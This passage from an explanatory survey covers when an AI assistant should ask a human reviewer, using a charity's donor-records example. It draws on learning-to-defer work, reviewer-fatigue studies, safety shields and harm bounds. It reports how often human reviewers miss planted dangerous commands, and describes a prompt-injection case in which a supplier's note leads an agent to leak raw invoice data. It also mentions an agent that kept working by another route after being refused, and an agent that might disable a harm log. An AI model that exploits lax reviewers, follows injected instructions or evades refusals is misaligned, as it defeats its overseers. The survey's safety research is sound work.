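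Asking also takes someone's time. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies a model that can call on another classifier, and shows that the call is worthwhile only if the expected drop in errors exceeds its cost. The same reasoning applies to calling on a person. Suppose an interruption is as bad for the charity as a 10-point rise in the chance of a mistake:

| Proposed action | Assistant is right | Manager is right | Gain from asking |
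|---|---|---|---|
| Delete exact duplicates | 98% | 99% | 1 point |
| Delete lapsed donors | 60% | 95% | 35 points |
| Run an unfamiliar database script | 55% | 50% | −5 points |

The assistant should ask the manager only about the lapsed donors. It is least sure about the script, but the manager can't read the script either, so the assistant should find another way to check it or leave it alone. If the assistant decided what to ask based only on its confidence, it would send the manager the script first.

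The loss above is hard to train on directly because it jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced it with a smooth loss that treats "defer" as one more label:

−ln(probability of the correct label) − [the person is right] × ln(probability of "defer")

The first term raises the probability of the correct label. The second raises the probability of "defer", but only on training cases that the person got right. The training data must therefore include the person's answers as well as the correct labels.

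The manager can still make a mistake even if the charity has made them the authority on donor records, so that their considered view is the correct label. For example, they might approve a deletion that they would have refused if they had read the request properly.

### Several people and limited time

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that, with several experts, the system should compare the model's best answer with the expert most likely to be right about the case. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) allows each expert a separate cost, such as a weight for errors plus a consultation fee.

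Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 100 points for the charity. On a question about erasure law, the manager is wrong 20% of the time and asking the manager adds a penalty of 2 points, for an expected total of 22. A data-protection adviser is wrong 1% of the time and asking the adviser adds 10 points, for an expected total of 11, so the assistant should ask the adviser.

The best person to ask can depend on what information the assistant sends with the question. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for choosing both. For each expert, the system finds the information that gives the lowest expected error plus a penalty for obtaining it, with "no information" as one option. It then adds a penalty for consulting that expert and picks the combination with the lowest total. For example, a one-page summary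 of the retention rules might add a penalty of 1 point and cut the manager's error rate to 6%. If the penalty for consulting the manager is 2, the manager's total is 6 + 2 + 1 = 9, which is less than the adviser's 11.

Collecting the training data can be expensive, because the standard method needs every expert's answer to every training case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that asks at most one expert per case and concentrates on the cases where the routing rules still under consideration disagree most. It matched the standard method's accuracy with less than 40% of the queries.

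When a budget is in daily use, each question also tires the person who answers it. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) model this in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* with a curve in which accuracy rises during a warm-up, peaks, and then falls as the person handles more cases. In one of their examples, accuracy rises from 90% to 100%, then falls towards 70%. The system learns when to defer while keeping the person's workload between a lower and an upper limit. In simulations, it was more accurate than methods that assume the person's accuracy stays constant, when each sent the person the same share of cases.

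A simpler way for the charity to apply a budget is to raise the threshold for asking in the settings file until the agent sends only as many questions as the manager will answer, such as about ten a day. Those will be the questions whose answers are expected to help the most.

### When the reviewer's accuracy changes

The November 2026 paper by Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick drops the assumption that fatigue follows a known curve. It uses the same comparison as before, except that the person's chance of being right depends on the time. A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one case to the next, uses the current case and whether the person's latest checked answers were right to estimate whether to defer. It gets this feedback only on cases it deferred.

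The researchers tested this on image labelling, using simulated experts whose accuracy was based on the records of three real annotators. Accuracy was higher than with a system that ignored time, rising from 90.4% to 93.7% for the annotator with the largest gain and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the one with the smallest. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

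Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of decline. Even with no feedback, accuracy in the first case was 93.3%. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern, such as when their accuracy dropped suddenly. A system that stops deferring to a tired person also stops getting evidence that the person has recovered, so it would need to ask an occasional question to check.

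The paper also tested its methods on X-ray diagnosis and hate speech, again with simulated experts. It exaggerated the radiologists' drift to make the methods easier to tell apart. Nobody has yet shown these gains when people review an AI agent's actions. Such a system would also keep a running record of an employee's mistakes, which the charity should use only to decide when to ask that employee.

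### How much reviewers catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled test of human review, published in August. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with a coding agent that asked for permission before acting. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Claude Code's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The checker blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the reverse happened six times.

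The testers also became less careful as a session went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The checker's block rate stayed flat.

These figures probably exaggerate how careless people are with their own work. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had no project of their own to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that they were being tested on the permission requests. Each saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, not the same person over a session. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it was making the checker the default. Even so, a reviewer who caught dangerous commands five times as often as these testers would still miss a third of them.

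Figures from real use suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are for safe commands, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans. Some of those rejections must be about quality rather than safety, but they show that people read plans and are willing to say no.

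The assistant should therefore ask about the clear-out once, before it starts, rather than before each command. A plan to "permanently delete everyone who has given nothing since 2019" is specific enough for the manager to object to. The software then has to keep the assistant to that plan, and the assistant has to ask again before departing from it.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. Across 40,000 runs, the average player missed a third of the threats, and misses rose towards the end of a run. The game isn't an academic study, and the late misses may have come from rushing to finish rather than fatigue. Players also blocked many safe commands. For example, 45% refused a routine command that deletes old build files.

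About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew to look for them. In Anthropic's test, one dangerous command appeared among many routine ones, and people caught it far less often than the players caught threats. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but people may well look harder when they expect trouble. This is a reason to let a classifier settle the routine cases, so that a question sent to the manager usually needs the manager's attention.

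Asking people fewer questions doesn't guarantee that they pay more attention to each one, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group saw 11 requests on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions.

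Many of those actions were harmless, and some people may have welcomed them. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also assigned some late participants to the standing rules without randomising. The result still suggests that people choose "ask" to put off a decision, and an operator shouldn't count that choice as protection.

Constant requests can also lead people to stop reviewing them altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed the command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust,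 since people may approve because of fatigue or pressure to deliver.

Fatigue can produce false alarms as well as misses. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

### The donor records with a fallible reviewer

Suppose the deletion has an 8% chance of being wrongful. With a perfect reviewer, asking cost 2 points and was clearly the best choice. If the reviewer approves some wrongful deletions but never refuses a permitted one, the expected cost is

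2 + 100 × 0.08 × share of wrongful deletions approved

A reviewer who catches 13.6% approves the other 86.4%, so asking loses 2 + 6.9 = 8.9 points. Proceeding loses 8 and declining loses 4.6. Asking is now the worst of the three because it interrupts the charity and gives it little protection.

Asking is better than proceeding if the reviewer catches more than 25% of wrongful deletions, but it is better than declining only if they catch more than 67.5%. At the classifier's original score of 0.4, declining loses only 3 points, so the reviewer would have to catch more than 97.5% for asking to be better. If the reviewer catches less than 42%, asking is not the best choice at any score. The assistant should then proceed when the score is below 4.8% and decline when it is above, as it would if no reviewer were available.

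The manager may be much better than the testers at catching bad requests, because the question concerns the manager's own donors and may be the only one the manager gets that day. The charity can check by occasionally sending the manager a request that ought to be refused, with execution switched off. It should estimate how often the manager catches the kind of request the assistant will send, since the wording can change the rate a lot.

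### What a good question contains

An agent's request can look harmless when the danger lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

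Hossain and colleagues propose four things to put in front of the reviewer:

- the user's original instruction, word for word
- the exact action, taken from the system's own record and not from the agent's description
- the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps, in one statement
- links to the evidence for each claim, with any gaps shown as gaps

In a test of this, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them violations. Each group of 20 saw a different kind of request. The last column below applies the groups' error rates to the donor records at an 8% risk and includes 5 points for each permitted deletion that the reviewer refuses.

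| What the reviewer saw | Violations approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Cost of asking at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 6.8 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 5.9 |
| Action, instruction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 5.2 |
| Same facts, organised around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 4.6 |

Better questions more than halved the approved violations, but even the best version only did as well as declining, which also loses 4.6 points. Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. Organising them around the effect reduced approved violations by a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but the interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so this could be chance. Organising the facts this way made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps,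 where both groups approved 7 of 30.

A clear statement of the effect also has a risk, because a reviewer may trust it when it is wrong. The statements in this experiment were correct. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should include false ones to find out whether people notice.

*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that requests also show whether the user can undo the action. In a good request about the donor records, the assistant would quote "clear out the old donor records" and state that the command permanently erases the records and gift history of about 3,000 people. It would say that it found no retention policy and hasn't confirmed that a backup exists. It would also offer the locked archive as an alternative, so that the manager doesn't have to choose between losing the records and stopping the work.

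The assistant also has to follow the person's answer. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent carried on using another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. If the manager refuses the deletion, the assistant should not use any command to erase those records.

### When nobody answers

The charity should decide in advance what the assistant will do if the manager doesn't reply in time. Suppose the manager always answers correctly but replies in time to only half the messages, and an unread message adds no loss. If the assistant declines when it hears nothing, the expected loss at 8% is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4.6 = 3.3 points, which is still better than the 4.6 points for declining straight away. If it treats silence as approval, the expected loss is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 points, which is worse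 than declining straight away.

The assistant can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as preparing the list of records, as long as it does nothing irreversible. The charity could also name a second person to ask. But the assistant shouldn't keep asking different people until one agrees, because each new reviewer is another chance for a mistaken approval.

Technical failures need a safe default too. Yan's prototype requests permission instead of acting automatically when a rule is missing, a connection fails or the classifier is uncertain. The system that Hossain and colleagues tested blocks any action whose history it can't reconstruct. This is safer, but agents completed only 76.7% of their harmless tasks when part of the record was missing. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a person, with a note of what is missing.

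Claude Code returns to manual approval after its checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This lets a stuck agent continue, but the twentieth block will often come late in a session, when the testers caught the fewest dangerous commands. Pausing to present a new plan might work better at that point, because users reject plans much more often than single actions.

### How rarely an agent can ask

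An agent that learns from a person's answers should need to ask less over time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study whether it can safely ask less when a single mistake may be irreparable. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the overall chance of avoiding it at every step. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own.

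Ideally, regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question would both approach zero as the number of steps grows. The paper proves that this is impossible in general. If the agent asks ever more rarely, in some worst cases it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, and knowing the right action in one section tells the agent nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps. It never asks about at least 90% of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds only about 0.0025% to the risk of catastrophe on average, but after roughly 450,000 of them, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is less than 1 in 10,000.

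The result is much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The agent keeps a set of candidate policies, occasionally asks the mentor at random, and gives less weight to candidates that disagree with the mentor. It also asks before taking an action if the mentor has never taken that action in a similar enough situation. Learning keeps mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations keeps the remaining mistakes small. Regret and the rate of asking then both approach zero.

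The share of steps on which an agent asks a person for help may fall slowly. The bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million steps is about 100,000 questions with one feature. With ten features, it is about 720,000, or nearly three steps in four. These are worst-case figures, and an agent might need far fewer questions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that an office assistant will soon stop asking.

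*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward, in a world where actions have lasting effects and nobody resets the agent after a mistake. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often. Earlier work on asking a mentor, including research on pessimistic agents, mostly focused on safety alone or assumed a limited number of situations.

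The guarantees depend on the mentor and on what the agent can observe. They hold only if advice about one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, an assumption called local generalisation. This assumption fails if two sets of donor records look identical to the assistant but the charity promised to erase only one of them.

The mentor must also follow a fixed policy and answer whenever the agent asks. The regret bound compares the agent only with this mentor, so it ensures safety only if the mentor is almost always safe. A reviewer who catches 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% later isn't safe and doesn't follow a fixed policy. If the manager starts approving deletions without reading the requests, the assistant will learn from those approvals and later delete similar records without asking.

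## Choosing cautious actions and looking several steps ahead

A reviewer's mistakes matter less if the assistant's fallback is an action that someone can undo, such as moving the donor records to the locked archive. Suppose archiving carries a penalty of 1 point for the extra work, plus 10 points if the charity forbids clearing out these records, since staff then have to notice the gap and restore them. The other penalties are the same as before: 100 points for a wrongful deletion, 2 for asking a reliable person and 5 for declining a permitted deletion. If p is the probability that the charity forbids the clear-out, archiving has an expected penalty of 1 + 10p.

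| p | Delete | Archive | Ask | Decline | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 4.95 | Delete |
| 8% | 8 | 1.8 | 2 | 4.6 | Archive |
| 40% | 40 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Ask |
| 70% | 70 | 8 | 2 | 1.5 | Decline |

Archiving has a lower expected loss than deleting when p is above 1.1%, and a lower expected loss than asking when p is below 10%. At 8%, the assistant should now archive the records instead of asking, which used to be the best choice. Archiving's advantage over asking is much larger if the reviewer is careless. With a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of wrongful deletions, the expected loss at 8% is 8.9 points for asking and 1.8 for archiving. If the assistant can't reach anyone, it should archive when p is up to about 27% and decline when p is higher.

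The loss is 10 points only if somebody notices the missing records in time. Suppose the archive erases its contents after 30 days, and one wrongful archiving in ten goes unnoticed until then. Nine of the ten lose 10 points each and one loses 100, so the average loss rises to 19. At 8%, the expected loss from archiving is now 2.5 points, and asking is better again. The archive should therefore keep the records until a person approves their deletion, and the assistant should report what it moved and how to restore it.

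Many tools have no undo button, so the designer has to create fallback actions in advance. The assistant could save an email as a draft instead of sending it, or schedule a payment for the next day so that someone can cancel it.

### Acting on the worst plausible explanation

The figure of 8% may be an average over very different explanations of the manager's request:

| Explanation | Probability | Chance that deletion is wrongful |
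|---|---|---|
| The manager meant every lapsed donor | 90% | 1% |
| The manager meant only duplicate entries | 8% | 65% |
| An auditor has asked for the gift history | 2% | 95% |

An agent using a pessimistic rule considers every explanation that is still plausible and judges each action by the one under which it would turn out worst, whereas an agent using expected losses considers only the average.

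michaelcohen (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describes an agent that works this way, a joint design with Marcus Hutter. The agent has a large set of world-models, each of which predicts what it will observe and how much reward it will get after any action. It takes the most probable models in order until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, β. The value of a plan is the lowest expected reward that any of those models gives it, and the agent picks the plan with the highest such value. It also estimates how much reward a human mentor would earn by acting instead. If the estimate beats the value of its own plan by a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act.

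In the charity's case, a small change in β moves the assistant from deleting the records to asking a person, at the other end of the range of responses. With β = 0.9, it considers only the first explanation. Deleting then has an expected loss of 1 point, so it deletes them. With β = 0.95, it also has to consider that the manager meant only duplicates. The worst expected loss is now 65 points for deleting, 7.5 for archiving and 4.95 for declining. Asking a reliable person has a loss of 2 points under either explanation, so the assistant asks.

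Three theoretical results hold for this design if the true environment is among the agent's world-models. The agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks for help approaches zero. The designer can also set β high enough that, for all events up to a chosen level of complexity that have never happened, the agent almost certainly won't cause one before the mentor does. The designer only has to judge how complex a description of a disaster could be, without defining the disaster itself.

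That protection covers only first occurrences. If a staff member once erased donor records by mistake, the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same. The method also requires far too much computation to run, and a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act. michaelcohen questions how useful the agent would be at a level of β that made people confident in its safety. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah notes that such an agent might end up always deferring to the mentor.

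### A bound on harm and its price

Yoshua Bengio and several co-authors turned the same idea into a check that rejects individual actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start from a set of hypotheses about the world, each with a prior probability that the agent updates as it collects data. The check ranks the hypotheses by their current probability and keeps a hypothesis if

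its probability ≥ α × combined probability of it and all likelier hypotheses

It then takes the highest chance of harm that any remaining hypothesis assigns to the proposed action, and rejects the action if that chance is above a limit.

With α = 0.1, only the first of the charity's explanations remains, because 8% is less than a tenth of 98%. The check then estimates the risk of deletion at 1%. With α = 0.05, the second explanation also remains, and the estimated risk rises to 65%. With α = 0.01, all three remain, and it rises to 95%.

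The guarantee depends on the true hypothesis's prior probability. If α is less than δ times that prior, where δ is the chance of failure the designer will accept, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the check's estimate for any action. The guarantee holds even if the agent's own behaviour influences its data, which is important because an agent learns mostly about what it does.

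Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent data. The bound is the estimate from the hypothesis with the largest product of probability and harm. For the charity, that is the hypothesis about duplicates, which gives an estimate of 65%. But the bound holds only after enough data, and the proof doesn't show how much that is.

Nobody knows the prior probability of the true hypothesis, and it is small when the set of hypotheses is large. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses and δ = 5%, α would have to be below about 0.00005. Nearly every hypothesis that the data haven't firmly ruled out can then block an action.

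The experiment used that many hypotheses. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode, so the most rewarding actions were often the most dangerous. Each setting was run for 10,000 episodes. With a very small α, the check rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, the check rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the check performed much like one that averaged over the hypotheses.

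So the experiment gives little reason to prefer the worst-case rule to the average in everyday use. The worst-case rule has a guarantee that the average lacks, but the guarantee requires a value of α at which the agent hardly acts. Even a check that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action, because taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

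Pessimism can also stop an agent from tampering with the record of harm. Suppose one hypothesis defines harm as records being lost, and another defines it as a loss appearing in the log. While the log works, no data can distinguish them. An agent that considered only the second might switch off the log. With a small enough α, the check almost certainly keeps both hypotheses, so it can reject the first attempt at tampering if the first hypothesis counts tampering as harmful.

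### Harm that appears two steps later

A cautious estimate for one action can still miss harm that comes later. Suppose the assistant has to move old records out of the database before an upgrade. It could move them to a temporary folder, which the server empties at midnight. Moving files erases nothing, so a classifier that sees only this step might give it a score of 0.02. The assistant can then try to copy the records from the folder to the archive, but the copy fails 20% of the time. Moving them straight from the database to the archive is safer because that command keeps the originals until it has checked the copy, and it loses records only 1% of the time.

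A shield is a component that blocks actions from which harm later on becomes too likely. It needs a model of what each action can lead to, and it works backwards from the unsafe states. The lowest risk that the agent can still achieve from a state s is

V(s) = 1 if s is unsafe; otherwise the minimum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. For the donor records, the calculation has two steps:

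1. From the temporary folder, copying the records out has a 20% risk of loss and leaving them there has a 100% risk. The lowest achievable risk is 20%.
2. From the database, moving the records to the folder therefore has a risk of 20%, moving them to the archive 1%, and leaving them alone 0%.

With a limit of 5%, the shield blocks the move to the folder and allows the other two actions. It has to intervene at the first step, because after the move even the safest action has a 20% risk.

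### From certain safety to probabilities

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) built shields to enforce rules that an agent must never break. Their method treats the environment as an opponent that always makes the worst move the model of the environment permits. The shield allows an action only if the agent can keep following the rules afterwards, whatever the opponent does.

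In one of their examples, a tank holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening it above 93 litres, since up to 6 more litres could arrive before anyone can close it. A check that acted only when the tank was nearly full would be too late to prevent an overflow.

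The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen. Replacement also works with an agent that has finished training. If the agent ranks its options, the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one, so an agent blocked from deleting something could archive it instead of refusing.

Complete safety is often impossible, because some small risk remains whatever the agent does. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows an action if

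δ × lowest risk after this action ≤ lowest risk after the safest action

Here δ is a strictness setting between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the smallest possible risk.

One test of the shield used the arcade game Pac-Man, where the harm was being caught by a ghost. On a small map with one ghost, the share of training games won rose from 4% to 84%. On the largest map, with four ghosts, the average score rose from −129 to 340, but the agent still won no games, because the shield looked only ten steps ahead and the ghosts could surround the player. The calculation was feasible because the shield left out everything irrelevant to safety, such as which dots the player had eaten. This cut one model from about 10^50 states to 10^12. Even so, the shield for the largest map took about six hours to compute on one processor.

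The comparison with the safest action works badly if that action has no risk. Leaving the donor records alone can't lose them, so the formula would block every action with even a slight risk of loss. Jansen and colleagues also suggest loosening the shield when the agent stops making progress. This may be fine in a game, but it would let an office assistant take bigger risks because it was stuck.

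These shields also assume that the agent knows which state it is in. Probabilistic logic shields, introduced in 2023, work with noisy sensors. They combine logical rules with the sensor's probabilities to estimate how likely each action is to be safe, then multiply the agent's probability of choosing the action by that estimate and rescale the results to sum to 1. Suppose the assistant would empty a folder with probability 80% and check its contents first with probability 20%, and there is a 30% chance that the folder holds the only copy of some records. The weights become 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the assistant still empties the folder 74% of the time. The method makes risky actions less likely but doesn't limit the total risk.

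### Why a shield has to block some safe behaviour

A relative limit on each action doesn't limit the total risk either. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent passes through three stages. The last stage has an unavoidable 10% risk of harm. At each of the first two, the agent can choose a safe action or one with a 10% risk of harm. Choosing the risky action once brings the total risk to 19%, which is less than twice the minimum, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows it at both stages. An agent that takes the risky action at both stages has a total risk of 27.1%.

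If the limit for the whole task is 20%, the second risky choice is acceptable only if the agent didn't make the first. The shield therefore has to keep a record of what the agent has done.

Even a shield with memory can't always be both safe and fully permissive. Suppose the assistant gets either a database job or an email job, each with probability 50%, and can do either job harmfully or harmlessly. The probability of harm must not exceed 50%. A plan that does harm in only one of the two jobs is within this limit, but a plan that does harm in both always causes harm. If the assistant gets the database job and proposes the harmful action, the shield can't detect what the assistant would have done with the email job. A shield that allows harm in both jobs lets through the plan that always causes harm, while one that blocks harm in either job interferes with a plan that was within the limit.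 Heck and colleagues prove that the same problem can arise for every limit strictly between 0 and 100%.

The proposed solution is a shield that blocks some acceptable plans, but allowing any more would make it unsafe. It starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the agent's past choices and adds each one to the allowed list if the worst plan the list would then permit is still within the limit. The order of the log matters because early choices can leave no room under the limit for later ones.

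An online version builds the list while the agent works, but it must update it only between tasks. If it updated during a task, the assistant could get the harmful database action approved whenever the database job came up, and the harmful email action whenever the email job came up. Each approval would look acceptable on its own, but together they would make harm certain.

The researchers tested several shields on simulated tasks. The table gives the results for a delivery drone that ignored safety, with a 20% limit on the chance of reaching a bad state such as a crash:

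| Shield | Chance of a bad state | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Only the safest actions | 0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed margin above the safest action | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built while the drone works | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from a log, without memory | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The shields with memory stayed within the limit and allowed many more choices than the strictest shield. With a limit of 5%, though, the shield built from a log allowed only 25.9% of choices. The fixed margin was unreliable. In a power-management task with a limit of 1%, it let an agent fail 47.9% of the time.

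### Shields for a model learned from data

All of those results assume that the shield's model has the right probabilities, but the charity would have to estimate how often a copy fails. If the first ten copies succeed, the simplest estimate is a failure rate of zero, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs up to 31%. After 100 successes and no failures, it runs up to 3.6%.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield from such intervals, assuming the worst probabilities they permit. With a limit of 5%, the shield would not allow the copy after ten successes, but it could after 100. In a larger model, all the intervals have to be right at once, so each must be wider and the charity would need more data.

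The shield tracks a violation budget, which is the probability of harm the agent is still allowed. Before each action, the agent assigns a budget to every state that could follow, and the average of those budgets must not exceed the current one. Each state's budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state.

Suppose the current budget is 5%. An action has a 90% probability of leading to state A, where the lowest risk is 2%, and a 10% probability of leading to state B, where the lowest risk is 20%. The agent needs an average budget of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, so the shield allows the action. If the interval for the probability of reaching B extends up to 20%, the worst-case average is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%, and the shield blocks the action.

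The paper proves that the shield always leaves the agent a permitted choice, and that every policy the shield permits stays within the limit if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. It also proves that, under some further conditions, the shield gives up little or no reward compared with the best policy that is safe under the worst-case probabilities. As more data narrow the intervals, the loss compared with the best safe policy for the real environment shrinks too.

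This is consistent with the impossibility result because the agent now has to give the shield more information. In the two-job example, the assistant must assign its budgets before it learns which job it will get. It can give the database job a budget of 100% and the email job 0%, or the reverse, and the shield then enforces that choice.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. Shields built from simple estimates often broke the limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met the limit, and with more samples their rewards rose towards those of a shield with the true model. The exception was a Pac-Man variant with slippery movement, where the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet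 the limit.

Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, with results averaged over three training runs, so the evidence for meeting the limit comes mainly from the proofs. The method also needs a simulator and some knowledge of which outcomes are possible. A thousand successful copies can't prove that a copy never corrupts the database, so the designer has to list the possible outcomes or assume a minimum probability for any outcome that can occur.

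### When a moral classifier labels the unsafe states

Every shield starts from a set of unsafe states. In Pac-Man it is obvious when a ghost has caught the player. If a moral classifier supplies the label instead, the proofs limit only the chance of reaching a state that the classifier flags. The real risk can be higher:

chance of harm ≤ chance of reaching a flagged state + chance of reaching a harmful state that the classifier misses

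A 1% limit therefore allows up to a 4% chance of harm if the agent has a 3% chance of ending in a harmful state without a flag. The chance of unflagged harm may grow once the shield is in place, because the agent will look for reward in the states still open to it. Bengio and colleagues list a related unsolved problem, making sure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

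False alarms also do more damage in a shield than in a check on single actions, because one wrongly flagged state can block every plan that passes through it. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 7.4% of harmless states, the rate at which TS-Guard flagged harmless tool calls, and these errors are independent. A harmless plan that passes through ten states then has a 54% chance of including at least one wrongly flagged state.

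The shield could use the classifier's score instead of a yes-or-no label. Bengio and colleagues describe this calculation:

chance of harm = Σ P(next state) × P(harm | next state)

If moving the records to the temporary folder loses them 20% of the time, and the classifier scores the loss at 0.4 and a safe copy at 0.02, the risk is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 9.6%. With a limit of 5%, the shield blocks the move. If the classifier had scored the loss at 0.1, the risk would have been 3.6% and the shield would have allowed the move. The calculation correctly carries the scores back to the earlier step, along with any errors in them, so the scores have to be calibrated on the states the agent actually reaches.

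A shield helps even when the classifier is imperfect, because it can detect when a harmless-looking step leads to a state that the classifier does classify as harmful. The charity can make this more reliable by defining unsafe states through facts wherever possible, such as whether a copy of a record still exists. Software can check that without judging whether losing the record would be wrong. To catch the midnight deletion, the shield would need only a small model that records whether each entry is in the database, the temporary folder, the archive or nowhere. Nobody could build a similar model of everything an office assistant might do, so the classifier would still have to assess the rest of its work.

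### Shields built from reasons

Another approach blocks actions that go against the agent's strongest moral reasons, without scoring how bad each outcome is. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) bases its design on the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons. The agent has rules that each connect a fact to a duty, and a ranking that settles some conflicts between the rules.

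Their example is a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. If someone is standing on the bridge, the robot has a duty to wait, because it might push them into the water. If someone is drowning, it has a duty to rescue them. The moral shield works out which duties apply, drops any that a higher-ranked duty overrides, and allows only actions that comply with the remaining duties. If the robot has to cross the occupied bridge to reach the drowning person and has no ranking for the two duties, it picks one at random.

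A "moral judge", who may be a person or a program, then corrects the robot by naming the duty it should have followed and the fact that supports that duty. The robot adds this rule if it is missing and ranks it above the rules it acted on. People can easily give feedback this way, and they could read a log of the rules to see why the robot acted as it did.

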